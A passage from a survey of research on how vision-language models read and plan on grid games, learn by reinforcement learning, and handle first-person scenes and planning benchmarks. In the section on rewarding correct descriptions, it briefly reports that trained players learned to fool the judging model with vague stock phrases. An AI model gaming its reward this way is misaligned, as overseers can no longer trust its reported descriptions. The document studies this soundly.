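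The test sets also differ in route length and number of holes, which could explain some of the drop from 89% to 17%. The larger boards that need four directions have a shortest route of 12.8 moves on average and about 19 holes, whereas a 10% chance of a hole on each square would give only about seven on boards of these sizes. A real A* program would still solve these boards, though in more steps. The model imitates the search one step at a time, so a longer search gives it more chances to make a mistake.

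The kind of extra route added in training also matters. Adding all shortest routes gave the best result on the distance test but only 3% on larger boards that need four directions. Adding up to five routes per board, some of them up to four moves longer than necessary, gave 13% on those larger boards. This is probably because only the longer routes give the model practice at detours, since a shortest route on an easy board never moves away from the goal.

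#### A thousand more boards

Neuhaus and colleagues continued training the A* model on 1,000 new boards that require moves in all four directions. Its accuracy rose from 17% to 55% on larger boards of that kind, and from 1% to 41% at distances 6 to 9 on the fixed-size test. The model also improved on boards with many turns, although the researchers had not selected the new boards for their number of turns.

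Accuracy on larger four-direction boards fell to 10% with ten new boards of extra data but rose to 27% with 100. The choice of boards also mattered. Training the A* model on 1,000 boards that need three directions brought it to 33% on four-direction boards. Training it on four-direction boards brought it to 72% on three-direction boards, more than the 65% it reached by training on three-direction boards directly.

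A* kept its earlier skills, and its score at distances 6 to 9 on the standard fixed-size boards rose from 62% to 91%. The model that writes step descriptions and updated coordinates improved on the new boards but got worse on most of the original tests. For example, its score on the fixed-size boards with familiar distances fell from 88% to 71%.

On the familiar and larger-board tests with four-direction boards, the improved A* model gave no readable answer in 17% of its remaining failures, and 94% of its other wrong answers were routes that led into a hole. A correct search never returns such a route, so the model must have made a mistake in the search or in copying out the result.

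### A newer model that needed no training

Without training on the task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solves 3% of the boards in the distance test from coordinates, while Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model released in 2026, solves 78%. Qwen3.5-2B also does much better on detours than the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, solving 42% of the larger boards that need moves in all four directions.

Fine-tuning it could do harm:

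| Qwen3.5-2B, coordinates (%) | Familiar | Larger boards | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 98 | 89 | 78 |
| Updated coordinates | 95 | 88 | 61 |
| Described steps and updated coordinates | 97 | 87 | 50 |
| The same, with all shortest routes in training | 96 | 93 | 79 |
| A* search | 99 | 95 | 83 |

The same format raised the older model's score from 3% to 83% but lowered the newer model's from 78% to 50%. Fine-tuning probably replaced a more flexible way of reasoning with a fixed procedure that suits short trips. The damage is barely noticeable on the familiar boards. At distances 6 to 9 on the fixed-size test, only A* improved on the 64% the model scored before fine-tuning.

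The best format therefore depends on the starting model, and a researcher who skipped the untrained baseline would have reported 50% as a success. The results for the larger Qwen3.5-4B need more caution because its untrained average over the main tests is 3% or 29%, depending on whether the grader reads the first or the last boxed answer. It also scores only 26% on the distance test before training, but some of its weakness probably comes from how it presents its answers.

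Neuhaus and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5 models only coordinates, so these results don't show whether the newer models can plan from a picture.

### Shuffled pictures and the case for visual thinking

Several groups have argued that models plan better when they reason in images, either by drawing the board as they go, as MVoT does, or by using internal vectors in place of pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues tested two models that use such vectors.

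Mirage, the model from *Machine Mental Imagery*, produces a few of these vectors, typically four, before it answers. The first stage of training teaches the model to match these vectors to a compressed version of a helper image, which for FrozenLake is the board with the correct route drawn in red arrows. At test time, the model produces the vectors without a helper image. The paper likens this to human mental imagery. Its main evidence on FrozenLake is that Mirage scores 76% on familiar boards, against 72% for the same base model trained to give only the moves.

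Neuhaus and colleagues trained the base model on the same pictures with different settings, and it scored 78% from moves alone, which removes Mirage's advantage. They then retrained Mirage with the helper images shuffled, so that the arrows no longer matched the board, and it scored 77%, compared with 76% with the correct images.

In *Ablate-to-Validate*, Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) intervened at test time instead. They let Mirage produce its vectors on 400 boards and replaced them just before it used them. Mirage scored 76.25% with its own vectors, between 74.75% and 76.25% with random vectors, and 75.75% with the first vector repeated. Only setting the vectors to zero lowered the score substantially, to 51.5%, possibly because zeros are unlike anything in the model's training.

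The most informative test replaced Mirage's vectors with ones made from the true helper image, which has the route drawn on it. The model scored 75%. The Mirage paper had found that models solve nearly every board after training with the helper image itself as input, so the image contains the answer, but Mirage gets nothing from its compressed form. The vectors seem to work as a fixed marker in the text rather than as a picture.

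The same kind of replacement test gave a different result for models trained to write depth maps as tokens from a fixed codebook. Replacing one model's tokens with random ones lowered its accuracy from 71% to 51%, and replacing them with correct ones raised it to 81%. MVoT's drawings also consist of codebook tokens, so Mirage's result doesn't show that MVoT's drawings have no effect on its answers.

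*LatentUM*, the other model that Neuhaus and colleagues tested, also uses codebook tokens for the boards it predicts after each move.

| Accuracy (%), picture input | Familiar | Larger boards | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentUM | 99 | 27 | 4 |
| Mirage, retrained | 76 | 29 | under 1 |
| Mirage, shuffled helper images | 77 | 31 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, described steps | 80 | 29 | 3 |

LatentUM's 19-point lead on familiar boards disappears on the larger ones. The 83% for coordinates is a less fair comparison than the last row, because those models never had to read a picture. Compared with the last row, predicting the board after each move gives no advantage outside the training sizes.

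The LatentUM paper argues that its model often fails because it reaches the goal without recognising that it has arrived, so it carries on moving. The model solved 41% of 7×7 boards and 12% of greyscale 6×6 boards, compared with 97% of ordinary 6×6 boards. But 87% of its moves on the 7×7 boards and 91% on the greyscale boards still brought it closer to the goal. The paper's explanation fits the greyscale results well, since a model that gets 91% of its moves right should complete most short routes. It is less convincing for the 7×7 boards. At 87% per move, the model would complete a typical five-move route only about half the time, so wrong moves could explain much of that failure.

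This is weaker evidence against visual thinking than the Mirage result. Models that reason by describing each step in words also fail the distance test, and this isn't usually taken as evidence that they ignore those descriptions. LatentUM may use its predicted boards but be unable to predict boards of a size it has never seen. The paper also retrained ThinkMorph, a larger model that draws its boards as full pictures, on the same 18,000 examples in the same format. ThinkMorph averaged 71% on familiar boards, so the amount of data can't explain LatentUM's 99%. ThinkMorph's pictures became noisier with each step.

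*Scaffolding Minds* offers the strongest evidence that internal pictures help on large boards. Its training set covers even-numbered board sizes from 8×8 to 32×32. Across the four sizes in its results table, fine-tuning on answers alone averages 52% and the full method 75%. On 32×32 boards, the scores are 18% and 55%. Mirage makes its target vectors by averaging the helper image into a compressed form, while *Scaffolding Minds* trains an encoder to keep whatever helps the model reach the right answer. But all four sizes in the table were in the training set, so the result shows that better internal pictures help a model learn large boards, not whether they would help on boards larger than any it has trained on.

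## Learning by play in FrozenLake, Sokoban and a simulated home

Most of the models described so far learned board games from worked answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead plays without being given answers and is adjusted according to the result of each game. This works well on small boards, where a three-billion-parameter model won about one game in seven before training and about four in five afterwards. It is much less clear whether such a model has learned to see the board better.

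### One round of training

1. A program draws a board and sends the model the picture and the rules.
2. The model writes some reasoning, then one or more moves.
3. The program plays the moves and sends a picture of the new board.
4. This repeats until the model wins, loses or runs out of turns.
5. The program gives a reward, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.
6. The training algorithm makes the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

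The last step must skip the pictures, because the model didn't produce them. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a standard algorithm that didn't skip them raised a small model's Sokoban score only from 14% to 18%.

A common algorithm for step 6 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same starting board:

```
advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group)
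                          / standard deviation of the group's rewards
```

Suppose a model tries one FrozenLake board eight times and reaches the goal twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that board, so it has to succeed sometimes, if only by luck, before it can improve.

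When the only reward comes at the end of a game, training reinforces everything the model wrote in a winning attempt. If a model playing FrozenLake misstates where a hole is but happens to avoid the real one, the wrong description becomes more likely along with the winning moves. So a model can get better at a game without getting better at reading the board.

### Four environments and one small model

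In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), a different group from GridProbe's, examined a model's internal workings while it learned this way. (VLM stands for vision-language model, another name for a multimodal model.) They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately in four environments, with 150 updates in each. Every update used eight attempts at each of 16 starting positions.

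They also wrote one question about the pictures in each environment, to test what the model sees when it doesn't have to play:

| | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Object search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | reach the goal, avoid holes | make 12 from two number cards with + or × | push boxes onto targets on a 6×6 board | find a named object in a furnished 3D room |
| View | from above | the cards | from above | first-person |
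| Actions | up to 3 turns, several moves each | up to 5 turns, one action each | one move per turn | up to 5 actions per turn |
| Main reward | 1 at the goal | for a formula that equals 12 | 10 when all boxes are on targets | 10 for stopping within 1.5 metres |
| Picture question | How many holes? (0–8) | What number is on the circled card? (2–10) | How many boxes? (1–7) | Which of nine objects is straight ahead? |
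| Score for guessing | 11% | 11% | 14% | 11% |

The rooms come from AI2-THOR, a simulator of home interiors.

To find where in the model the information is, they used probes, which are small separate networks meant to answer the picture question from the model's internal numbers at one point. They placed probes at the output of the vision encoder and at layers 17 and 35 of the language model, and repeated the measurement at 11 stages, from the untrained model to the end of training.

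| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (%), October 2026 | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Object search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won before training | 15.6 | 1.6 | 13.5 | not given |
| Games won after training | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 | not given |
| Picture question, before training | 28.9 | 82.2 | 25.0 | 78.8 |
| Probe on the vision encoder, lowest to highest | 65.6–68.9 | 97.8–100 | 20.7–23.6 | flat |
| Probe on layer 17, before training | 80.6 | not given | 47.9 | not given |
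| Probe on layer 17, best during training | 93.3 | not given | 63.6 | not given |

Accuracy on the picture questions rose in all four environments, by up to about 11 points. A copy of the model that trained on 2,400 expert games per environment did not improve on these questions.

The FrozenLake prompt and the paper's appendix both describe the ice as slippery, but it probably wasn't. The study builds on VAGEN's code, in which Wang and colleagues had switched slipping off. Even perfect play can't win 78% of games on Gym's default slippery board, and this model had only three turns.

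### Does the evidence support the title?

According to the title, training changes what the model attends to but doesn't improve perception. The evidence that perception didn't improve is that probe results stayed flat for the vision encoder, while they rose inside the language model.

Before training, a probe on layer 17 could read the number of holes 80.6% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. The information had reached the middle of the model, but the model failed to use it. The earlier *Grid2Matrix* result, in which a small network recovered every cell of a grid from a frozen encoder, suggests the same thing.

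The flat line is weaker evidence than it looks. On Sokoban the encoder's probe scored 21–24%, not far above guessing, while the probe on layer 17 of the untrained model scored 47.9%. The language model gets the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained at least as much information about the boxes as layer 17 did, even though the probe couldn't extract it. The probe measures how easily a small network can read the features, so a flat score doesn't show that the features stayed the same, as Zhang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge.

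The attention score for each type of token is the average attention those tokens receive divided by the average over all tokens. Image tokens started at 0.34 and ended at 0.36, while text tokens went from 2.70 to 2.66. Based on these figures, about 72% of the tokens were image tokens, and their share of the total attention rose from roughly 24.5% to 25.8%.

That is a tiny change, so they tested directly whether more attention to the picture helps. They took the untrained model and added a constant λ to the attention scores of image tokens in the later half of the layers:

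```
weight of an image token  ∝  exp(score + λ)
weight of a text token    ∝  exp(score)
```

With λ = 1, each image token would weigh about 2.7 times as much relative to the text as before. The boost raised accuracy on the picture question by 5.0 points in FrozenLake (nine more correct answers out of 180), 1.1 in EzPoints (two out of 180), 2.9 in Sokoban (four out of 140) and 1.8 in object search. Boosting the text tokens instead lowered the FrozenLake score by 5.6 points, so favoring the image tokens seems right. But the first three gains are small enough that they could easily be chance.

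The effect was larger in Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model. A boost with a trained strength raised its hole-counting accuracy from 42.2% to 53.3%, slightly above the 51.9% reached after a full run of reinforcement learning. The comparison is uneven because the boost was trained on counting questions with answers, while the reinforcement learning run trained the model only by having it play the game. Still, the gain shows that the model could count better with its existing image features.

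So the first half of the title has some support. Whether the second half does depends on what "perceive" means. If it means reading what is on the board, the models did improve, since they answered more questions about the pictures correctly. But the study did not find any improvement in the vision encoder.

#### Most of the gain is something else

The picture questions improved by at most 11 points, and the FrozenLake win rate by 62. Better seeing can't account for most of that.

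In EzPoints, the untrained model read 82.2% of the circled cards correctly, even though the test pictures were blurred, but it won only 1.6% of the games. A player that has read both cards only needs to choose between + and ×, so choosing at random would win half the time. The model must therefore have been failing at the procedure, which is to give exactly one card, operator or equals sign per turn and to finish with the equals sign. Training taught it to follow this procedure, and its win rate rose by 80 percentage points.

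Something similar may have happened in FrozenLake. On the 4×4 board from the first section, a player that locates itself and the goal but ignores the holes wins 45% of the time. A model could raise its win rate from 16% to well over 40% just by learning to head for the goal. Zhang, Liao and colleagues did not report that baseline for their boards. They also tested the attention boost only on picture questions, not on play.

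### Boards and rooms

On both the flat boards and in the 3D rooms, the trained model won more often and answered questions about the picture more accurately. Probes inside the language model also became more accurate, while probe accuracy on the encoder stayed about the same. Counting stayed weak, and even if the full 11-point gain applied to FrozenLake, the trained model would count the holes correctly only about 40% of the time. In the rooms, it could already name the object in front of it 78.8% of the time. Its original training had prepared it to recognise objects such as toasters, and the question about the rooms didn't cover how far away anything was or what stood behind it.

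The paper gives no win rate for object search, but Wang and colleagues trained the same 3B model on the same kind of task in AI2-THOR. They compared several ways of making the model reason before it moves:

| Success (%), Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2025 | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Object search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | 14 | 14 | 24 |
| Trained, moves only | 57 | 9 | 0 |
| Trained, free reasoning | 57 | 68 | 67 |
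| Trained, describes the scene and predicts the next one | 61 | 71 | 79 |
| The same, with rewards for correct descriptions | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| *GPT-5, not tuned* | *70* | *77* | *78* |

Object search was no harder to learn than FrozenLake and Sokoban, but models could not learn it without reasoning. In Sokoban, surprisingly, the model that wrote only moves did as well as the one that reasoned freely.

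These scores don't carry over from one study to another. GRPO reached only 20% on Sokoban in Wang and colleagues' study, but 80% in the later study by Zhang, Liao and colleagues. The boards or the amount of training must have differed a great deal.

#### Coordinates from a picture

Neuhaus and colleagues found that a model did best on FrozenLake when it kept rewriting the coordinates of everything on the board, but their models that did this received the board as text. Wang and colleagues tried it from pictures. They required the model to describe the scene in ordinary sentences, in a grid of symbols, or in a list of coordinates:

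| Success (%) | Sentences | Symbol grid | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 61 | 49 | 28 |
| FrozenLake | 71 | 49 | 63 |

Having the model give positions as coordinates cut its Sokoban score by more than half. Wang and colleagues think the model can't locate things in the picture well enough to give exact positions, and GridProbe's localization scores for small models are consistent with this explanation. A sentence such as "the box is to the right of the player" leaves less room for error.

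### Rewarding correct descriptions

One remedy for ordinary rewards, which can reinforce a misreading, is to reward correct reading too. In the VAGEN runs, a second language model compares what the player wrote with the true positions. It adds up to half a point to the reward for the description of the current scene and up to half a point for the prediction of the next one. The algorithm also calculates the credit for each turn before distributing it over the words in that turn. Together, the two changes raised the Sokoban score by 18 points, but the other two scores by only 2 or 3.

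The players also learned to fool the judge. Some developed stock phrases that were vague enough to pass on almost any board.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *G1*, got a different result from a similar reward. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four games, each separately:

- 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones
- Shisen-Sho, where the player picks two identical tiles that a path with at most two turns can connect
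- Shisen-Sho with small photographs on the tiles
- Swap, where the player exchanges neighbours to line up three of a kind

One version was trained with reinforcement learning alone. The other was first trained on 1,000 examples per game, each with a correct description of the board and reasoning from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Average game score, 2025 | 2048 | Shisen-Sho | Shisen-Sho, photographs | Swap |
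|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 701 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not trained | 246 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 759 | 12.8 | 8.0 | 0.05 |
| Examples first, then reinforcement learning | 1,070 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 892 | 15.3 | 8.7 | 0.43 |

On 2048, the model that learned only by playing came to ignore the picture and move at random. There are four possible moves and most boards have something to merge, so it earned rewards even when it described the board wrongly. A full Shisen-Sho board has 2,016 possible pairs of tiles, and a model that misreads the tiles almost never picks a matching pair. In that game, the model began listing each tile with its coordinates without being told to, and the lists became common before its scores rose. Rewards seem to teach a model more about seeing when it can rarely earn them without seeing,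 and FrozenLake is closer to 2048 than to Shisen-Sho in this respect.

Chen and colleagues also measured seeing and reasoning separately, which few of these studies do:

```
perception accuracy = share of answers that describe the whole board correctly
reasoning accuracy  = among those answers, the share whose move earns a reward
```

They then gave the model an extra reward for a fully correct description of a Shisen-Sho board. Its descriptions improved faster, but its game scores didn't. They explain that a player doesn't need all 64 tiles to find one pair. The VAGEN reward may have helped in Sokoban because a misplaced box can lose the game and because the reward gave partial credit.

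### Gains outside the games

The tests described so far used the games the model trained on, or questions about them. In *Game-RL*, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether game training helps with other tasks. They turned 30 games into questions with checkable answers, such as where the Sokoban player ends up after four moves. They then used GRPO to train three models on 5,000 questions from 20 of the games, without having the models play.

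| Study | Training games | General benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | 20 games, as questions | MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision, MMBench, MMMU, MMMU-Pro, CharXiv | 1.9 to 2.7 points on average |
| Chen and colleagues | 2048, two kinds of Shisen-Sho, Swap | none | |
| Wang and colleagues | Sokoban, FrozenLake, object search, a robot arm, redrawing images as code | none | |
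| Zhang, Liao and colleagues | FrozenLake, EzPoints, Sokoban, object search | none | |

The seven benchmarks cover charts, mathematics with diagrams, and general questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 50.0% to 52.7%, InternVL2.5-8B from 45.8% to 48.4%, and InternVL3-8B from 54.2% to 56.1%. The three models gained 1.2 to 3.8 points on the ten games held out of training and 6.3 to 7.2 points on the training games.

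*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma et al., 2026) likewise reports that a 7B model trained on simple arcade games like Snake improved on MathVista and on questions from many school and university subjects.

#### Is it the games?

Gains of two or three points could come from better perception, better reasoning, or better answering habits. Strict answer formats don't explain the gains in Game-RL, because a language model graded the answers and accepted any wording of the right one.

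The best control in the paper uses other training data. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same kind of training on mathematics questions instead of games:

| Gain (points), Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Seven general benchmarks | Ten held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 questions from MAVIS (geometry and functions) | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 questions from Multimodal-Open-R1 (mostly geometry) | 1.9 | 1.2 |
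| 8,000 questions from MultiMath (varied mathematics) | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 5,000 game questions | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Game questions and MultiMath together | 3.3 | 3.8 |

Training on game questions worked about as well as training on mathematics, which is impressive given that three of the seven benchmarks test mathematics. But it also suggests that much of the general gain comes from practice at reasoning towards a checkable answer, whatever the subject. The gain specific to games appears in the right-hand column, where training on game questions beat training on mathematics by at least 1.5 points. Tong and colleagues don't report results for training on game questions without the pictures, which would show how much of the gain depends on seeing them.

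Tong and colleagues compared 140 of InternVL2.5-8B's answers to general benchmark questions by hand, before and after training. Its reading of the image got better in 19 and worse in 8. Its reasoning got better in 12 and worse in 9, which is hardly a difference. They had frozen the vision encoder, so the image features did not change and any better reading must have come from the language model. This is firmer support for the October study's account than the flat probe, although 140 answers is a small sample.

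### Why the results on transfer differ

The studies mostly don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A 60-point rise on FrozenLake includes gains from learning the interface and the general direction of the goal. Neither helps with geometry diagrams, so neither can contribute to a two-point rise on MathVista.

Variety in the training data matters too, and FrozenLake alone provides only one set of tiles and one goal. *Code2Logic* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Game-RL*, trained a 3B model on about 5,000 questions drawn from 4, 10 or 20 games. Training on 20 games gave the best scores on both unseen games and general benchmarks, but the gains were only 1.8 and 1.2 points, respectively.

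Even Game-RL's training transferred unevenly to actual play. On ING-VP, a separate set of interactive puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved nothing before or after training in the standard setup. In an easier setup, its score rose from 18% to 36% on mazes and from 26% to 62% on the Tower of Hanoi, but only from 13% to 15% on Sokoban. Mazes and Sokoban were both among the training games, so familiarity doesn't explain the difference between them. Deadlocks might, since they occur in Sokoban but not in mazes.

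Finally, the training methods differ in which part of the model they change. Game-RL did not change the vision encoder, and its models improved on average on general images. GridProbe's board-reading training changed the encoder, and the model lost 17 points on a general benchmark. Nobody has run the seven general benchmarks on the models that learned by playing FrozenLake or Sokoban, so we don't know whether playing a single game helps, harms or has no effect on performance elsewhere.

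## The same abilities in first-person scenes, photographs and simulated homes

After training on games, a small model found objects in simulated 3D rooms about as often as it solved Sokoban levels, so a realistic-looking scene is not always harder than a grid. How hard a scene is depends a lot on which of the difficulties missing from grids it includes.

### What a grid leaves out

| | On most grids | In a home or a street |
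|---|---|---|
| View | the whole board, from above | whatever is in front of the camera |
| Movement | one cell, in one of four directions | any distance, at any angle |
| Result of an action | always what the rules state | a grip slips, a door sticks |
| Clutter | a few kinds of tile, explained in the prompt | many irrelevant objects, some hiding others |
| Objects | the same drawing every time | unfamiliar shapes, seen from any side |
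| Mistakes | the program reports a failure or shows the new board | the agent has to notice them |

Researchers can restore some of this within a grid. Gym's slippery ice makes outcomes uncertain, and the agent in Mini-BEHAVIOR has a facing direction. But a board drawn from above has only one viewpoint, and its distances are always whole numbers of cells.

Realistic scenes also give models clues that a grid doesn't. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost on Campus*, point out that a model looking for a refrigerator can head for the kitchen without understanding the room's geometry. So a higher or lower score on a realistic test means little unless the same study includes an abstract version for comparison. VSP's New York street map, where the best model scored 11%, differed from the mazes in too many ways to serve that purpose.

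### The same rooms from inside, from above and in text

In *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024) introduced SPACE, a benchmark with ten environments, each presented in three ways. In the first-person version, the model sees the view from a camera at its own position. In the map version, it sees a flat, coloured overhead picture of the 2.5 m × 2.5 m area around it. The text version gives the same map as an array of characters. Even the maps leave out most of the layout, so the model has to piece it together.

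The model first watches a walkthrough. It then answers multiple-choice questions about the direction of a landmark, the distances between landmarks, and which of four sketch maps is right. It also has to navigate, once by repeating the route from the walkthrough and once by finding a shortcut after a walkthrough that took detours. Ramakrishnan and colleagues score navigation by success weighted by path length (SPL):

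```
SPL = average over all trips of
      success (1 or 0) × shortest distance / larger of (distance travelled, shortest distance)
```

A model that reaches the goal by a route twice as long as necessary earns 0.5 for that trip. The table averages the three kinds of question and the two navigation tasks:

| Score (%), 2024 | First-person | Map picture | Map as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions | 33.9 | 31.6 | 36.2 |
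| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions | 30.3 | 34.2 | 40.4 |
| People, questions | 87.5 | 88.5 | 70.0 |
| *Random guessing, questions* | *25* | *25* | *25* |
| GPT-4o, navigation | 6.5 | 24.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, navigation | 3.7 | 14.6 | 23.3 |

Replacing the first-person view with a map raised navigation scores by 18 points for GPT-4o and 11 for Claude. The map hardly helped with the questions, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on them. The first-person view evidently caused much of the difficulty with navigation, but the models couldn't assemble a layout from pieces in either view. People, by contrast, did worst with text.

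SPACE also has a maze task in which the model sees the entire board. GPT-4o reached the exit in 10.4% of these mazes when they were presented as pictures and 21.5% when they were presented as text. These scores are so low that a first-person view could not reduce them much, so SPACE can't show what grid tests miss in a model that has mastered them.

In *Before We Trust Them* (2026), the newer GPT-5 found a valid route on every text map it received, at all three levels of difficulty, while GPT-4o did poorly on the harder ones. No SPACE scores seem to have been published for models of GPT-5's generation, but a newer benchmark includes a similar comparison.

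#### Exploring three rooms

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates layouts on a grid but hides the grid from the model. Each layout has three connected 6×6 rooms with four objects in each, and every object faces north, south, east or west. The model explores by turning, looking, and going to an object it can see, for up to 20 steps. In the text world, looking returns a phrase such as "chair is front-left and near". In the visual world, looking returns a 3D picture of the same room from the same spot. The model then answers questions about the layout, such as where every object is or what it would see from another position.

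To separate exploring from understanding, the researchers also had a program explore and gave the model its record to read.

| Average score (%), February 2026 | Explores, text | Explores, pictures | Reads the record, text | Reads the record, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 83.9 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 57.3 | 86.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9 | 29.6 | not given | 43.1 |
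| People | 86.7 | 96.4 | not tested | not tested |

(Both record columns use the same exploring program. Zhang, Huang and colleagues' main results use a more thorough one for text, which lifts GPT-5.2 to 90.4% and makes the cost of pictures look larger.)

The two best models scored 24 to 27 points lower when working from pictures, regardless of who did the exploring. When the researchers gave them the true map, both scored about 95% in both worlds. They could therefore answer the questions, and most of the loss came from building the map.

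Zhang, Huang and colleagues had the models write out their current map after every step. In the visual world, GPT-5.2's final maps had 20.2% of the objects facing the right way, and Gemini's had 32.2%. Guessing among four directions would give about 25%. With text, both scored above 90%. The maps also got worse over time. From one step to the next, GPT-5.2 placed an object it had already seen further from its true position than before in 44% of the checks with pictures and 32% of those with text. When the researchers secretly moved or turned some objects, the models tended to keep the old layout, more so with pictures than with text.

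Exploration was a separate weakness, which a fully visible board doesn't test. The program covered the rooms in about nine steps, while GPT-5.2, working from pictures, took 17 and did worse. GPT-5.2 tended to go to any new door before it had finished looking around the current room.

### Recognising a place from another side

A top-down board always has the same viewpoint. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts the Four Mountains Test, a clinical memory test, to examine what happens when the viewpoint changes. The model is shown a picture of a landscape with four peaks, then has to pick the same place out of four pictures. The colours and lighting always differ from the first picture. The camera stays in the same position in 20 of the 100 trials and moves 45° to 180° around the landscape in the other 80.

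| Correct (%), September 2026 | Camera in the same place | Camera moved | Camera moved, wrong answers less similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65 | 39 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90 | 19 | 25 |
| One person | 100 | 82 | not given |
| *Random guessing* | *25* | *25* | *25* |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, which read GridProbe's boards almost perfectly, did only 14 points better than guessing here once the camera moved.

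Frey concludes that the leading models have a map of the place but that it is too coarse. The most similar wrong answer differs from the right one by a typical shift of 6.8 m per peak in the hard version and 31.4 m in the easier one. Only the larger difference is enough for Gemini to pick the right answer. The open models may just be matching pictures, which would better explain why they gained almost nothing from the easier wrong answers. After a 135° turn, all the models together were right only 15% of the time, which is worse than guessing and suggests that a superficial resemblance misled them.

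Turning is much less of a problem in text now. Sidhu and Hockenmaier found that even a 7B Qwen model followed every two-dimensional route given in compass directions. When "left" depended on which way the agent was facing, GPT-4o still had trouble but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

### Planning directly or checking facts for a planner

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a model on two kinds of task. The first kind of task is restacking coloured blocks, shown in photo-realistic pictures. The second is household chores for a simulated robot, which sees the rooms through its own camera. Each kind has 75 tasks across three levels of difficulty.

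When the model plans directly, it gets the current picture, the goal in words and a list of the possible actions. It outputs a plan or a single action, the program carries out one action, and the model plans again from the new picture.

The other method leaves the planning to a classical planner, a search program that works from a formal list of what each action requires and changes. The model only judges statements about the scene:

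1. It answers a yes-or-no question for every fact the planner needs, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?"
2. The planner takes the answers as the state of the world and computes a sequence of actions.
3. Before each action, the model checks that the action's conditions hold, and afterwards that it had the expected effect.
4. If an answer doesn't match what the planner expects, the model goes through all the facts again and the planner makes a new plan.

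The table shows the success rates averaged over five open models of 27 to 78 billion parameters:

| Success (%) | Blocks, simple | Medium | Hard | Household, simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model plans directly | 22 | 6 | 1 | 58 | 27 | 18 |
| Model checks facts for a planner | 67 | 47 | 24 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

The better method differs between the two domains. Checking facts solves 46% of the block tasks, compared with 9% for planning directly, but in the household direct planning leads by 34% to 5%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 show the same reversal. The realistic scenes are therefore much harder for a model that checks facts but much easier for one that plans directly.

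#### Why the better method changes

In the block scenes, the stronger models answer questions such as "is this block on that one?" almost perfectly, and the planner never makes a logical mistake. In the household scenes, even the strongest model gets fewer than 90% of answers right for "next to", "open" and "reachable". On Li and colleagues' printer board, "next to the table" meant that two cells were neighbours, but with a robot's camera the model has to judge distance.

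These errors compound, as they do when a model reads a large board. One episode can need up to 120 answers, and a single wrong one can make the planner's representation of the world badly wrong. With 99% accuracy and independent errors, only about 30% of such episodes would have no wrong answers. A wrong "no" can leave the planner with no possible plan, while a wrong "yes" makes it try an impossible action repeatedly.

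Direct planning can succeed on the household tasks without the pictures. When Merler and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank images, InternVL3.5 38B's success rate fell from 16% to 4% on the block tasks but stayed at 24% on the household tasks. The goal, the list of actions and general knowledge of chores were enough to solve those household tasks, so the model's score on them isn't evidence that it used the pictures. The prompt also helps by describing in words the objects that the camera can't see.

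ViPlan's household tasks are also less realistic than their pictures suggest. The simulator skips the robot's movements and goes straight to the result of each action. It adds name labels to identical objects and, in the fact-checking method, fills in facts that the camera can't see. The tasks do keep the first-person view, the clutter and the occasional failed action. ViPlan's blocks scores are out of date, since Gemini 3.8 Flash solved every blocks problem in VSP's format in November 2026.

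### Recovering from a mistake

ViPlan includes a small test of recovery. In one variant of the fact-checking method, the model gets a reminder of the action that failed and its own earlier answers. The reminder made no difference on the blocks (47% with and without it) and hardly any in the household (5% against 4%).

A grid is enough to study how models revise a failed plan. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a railway puzzle in which the model adds track to a board and a simulator then runs all the cars at once. If the cars crash or derail, the model sees pictures of the failure and submits a whole new layout, with up to five attempts in total. On 200 hard puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of nine models, solved 30.5% on the first attempt and 59.5% within five.

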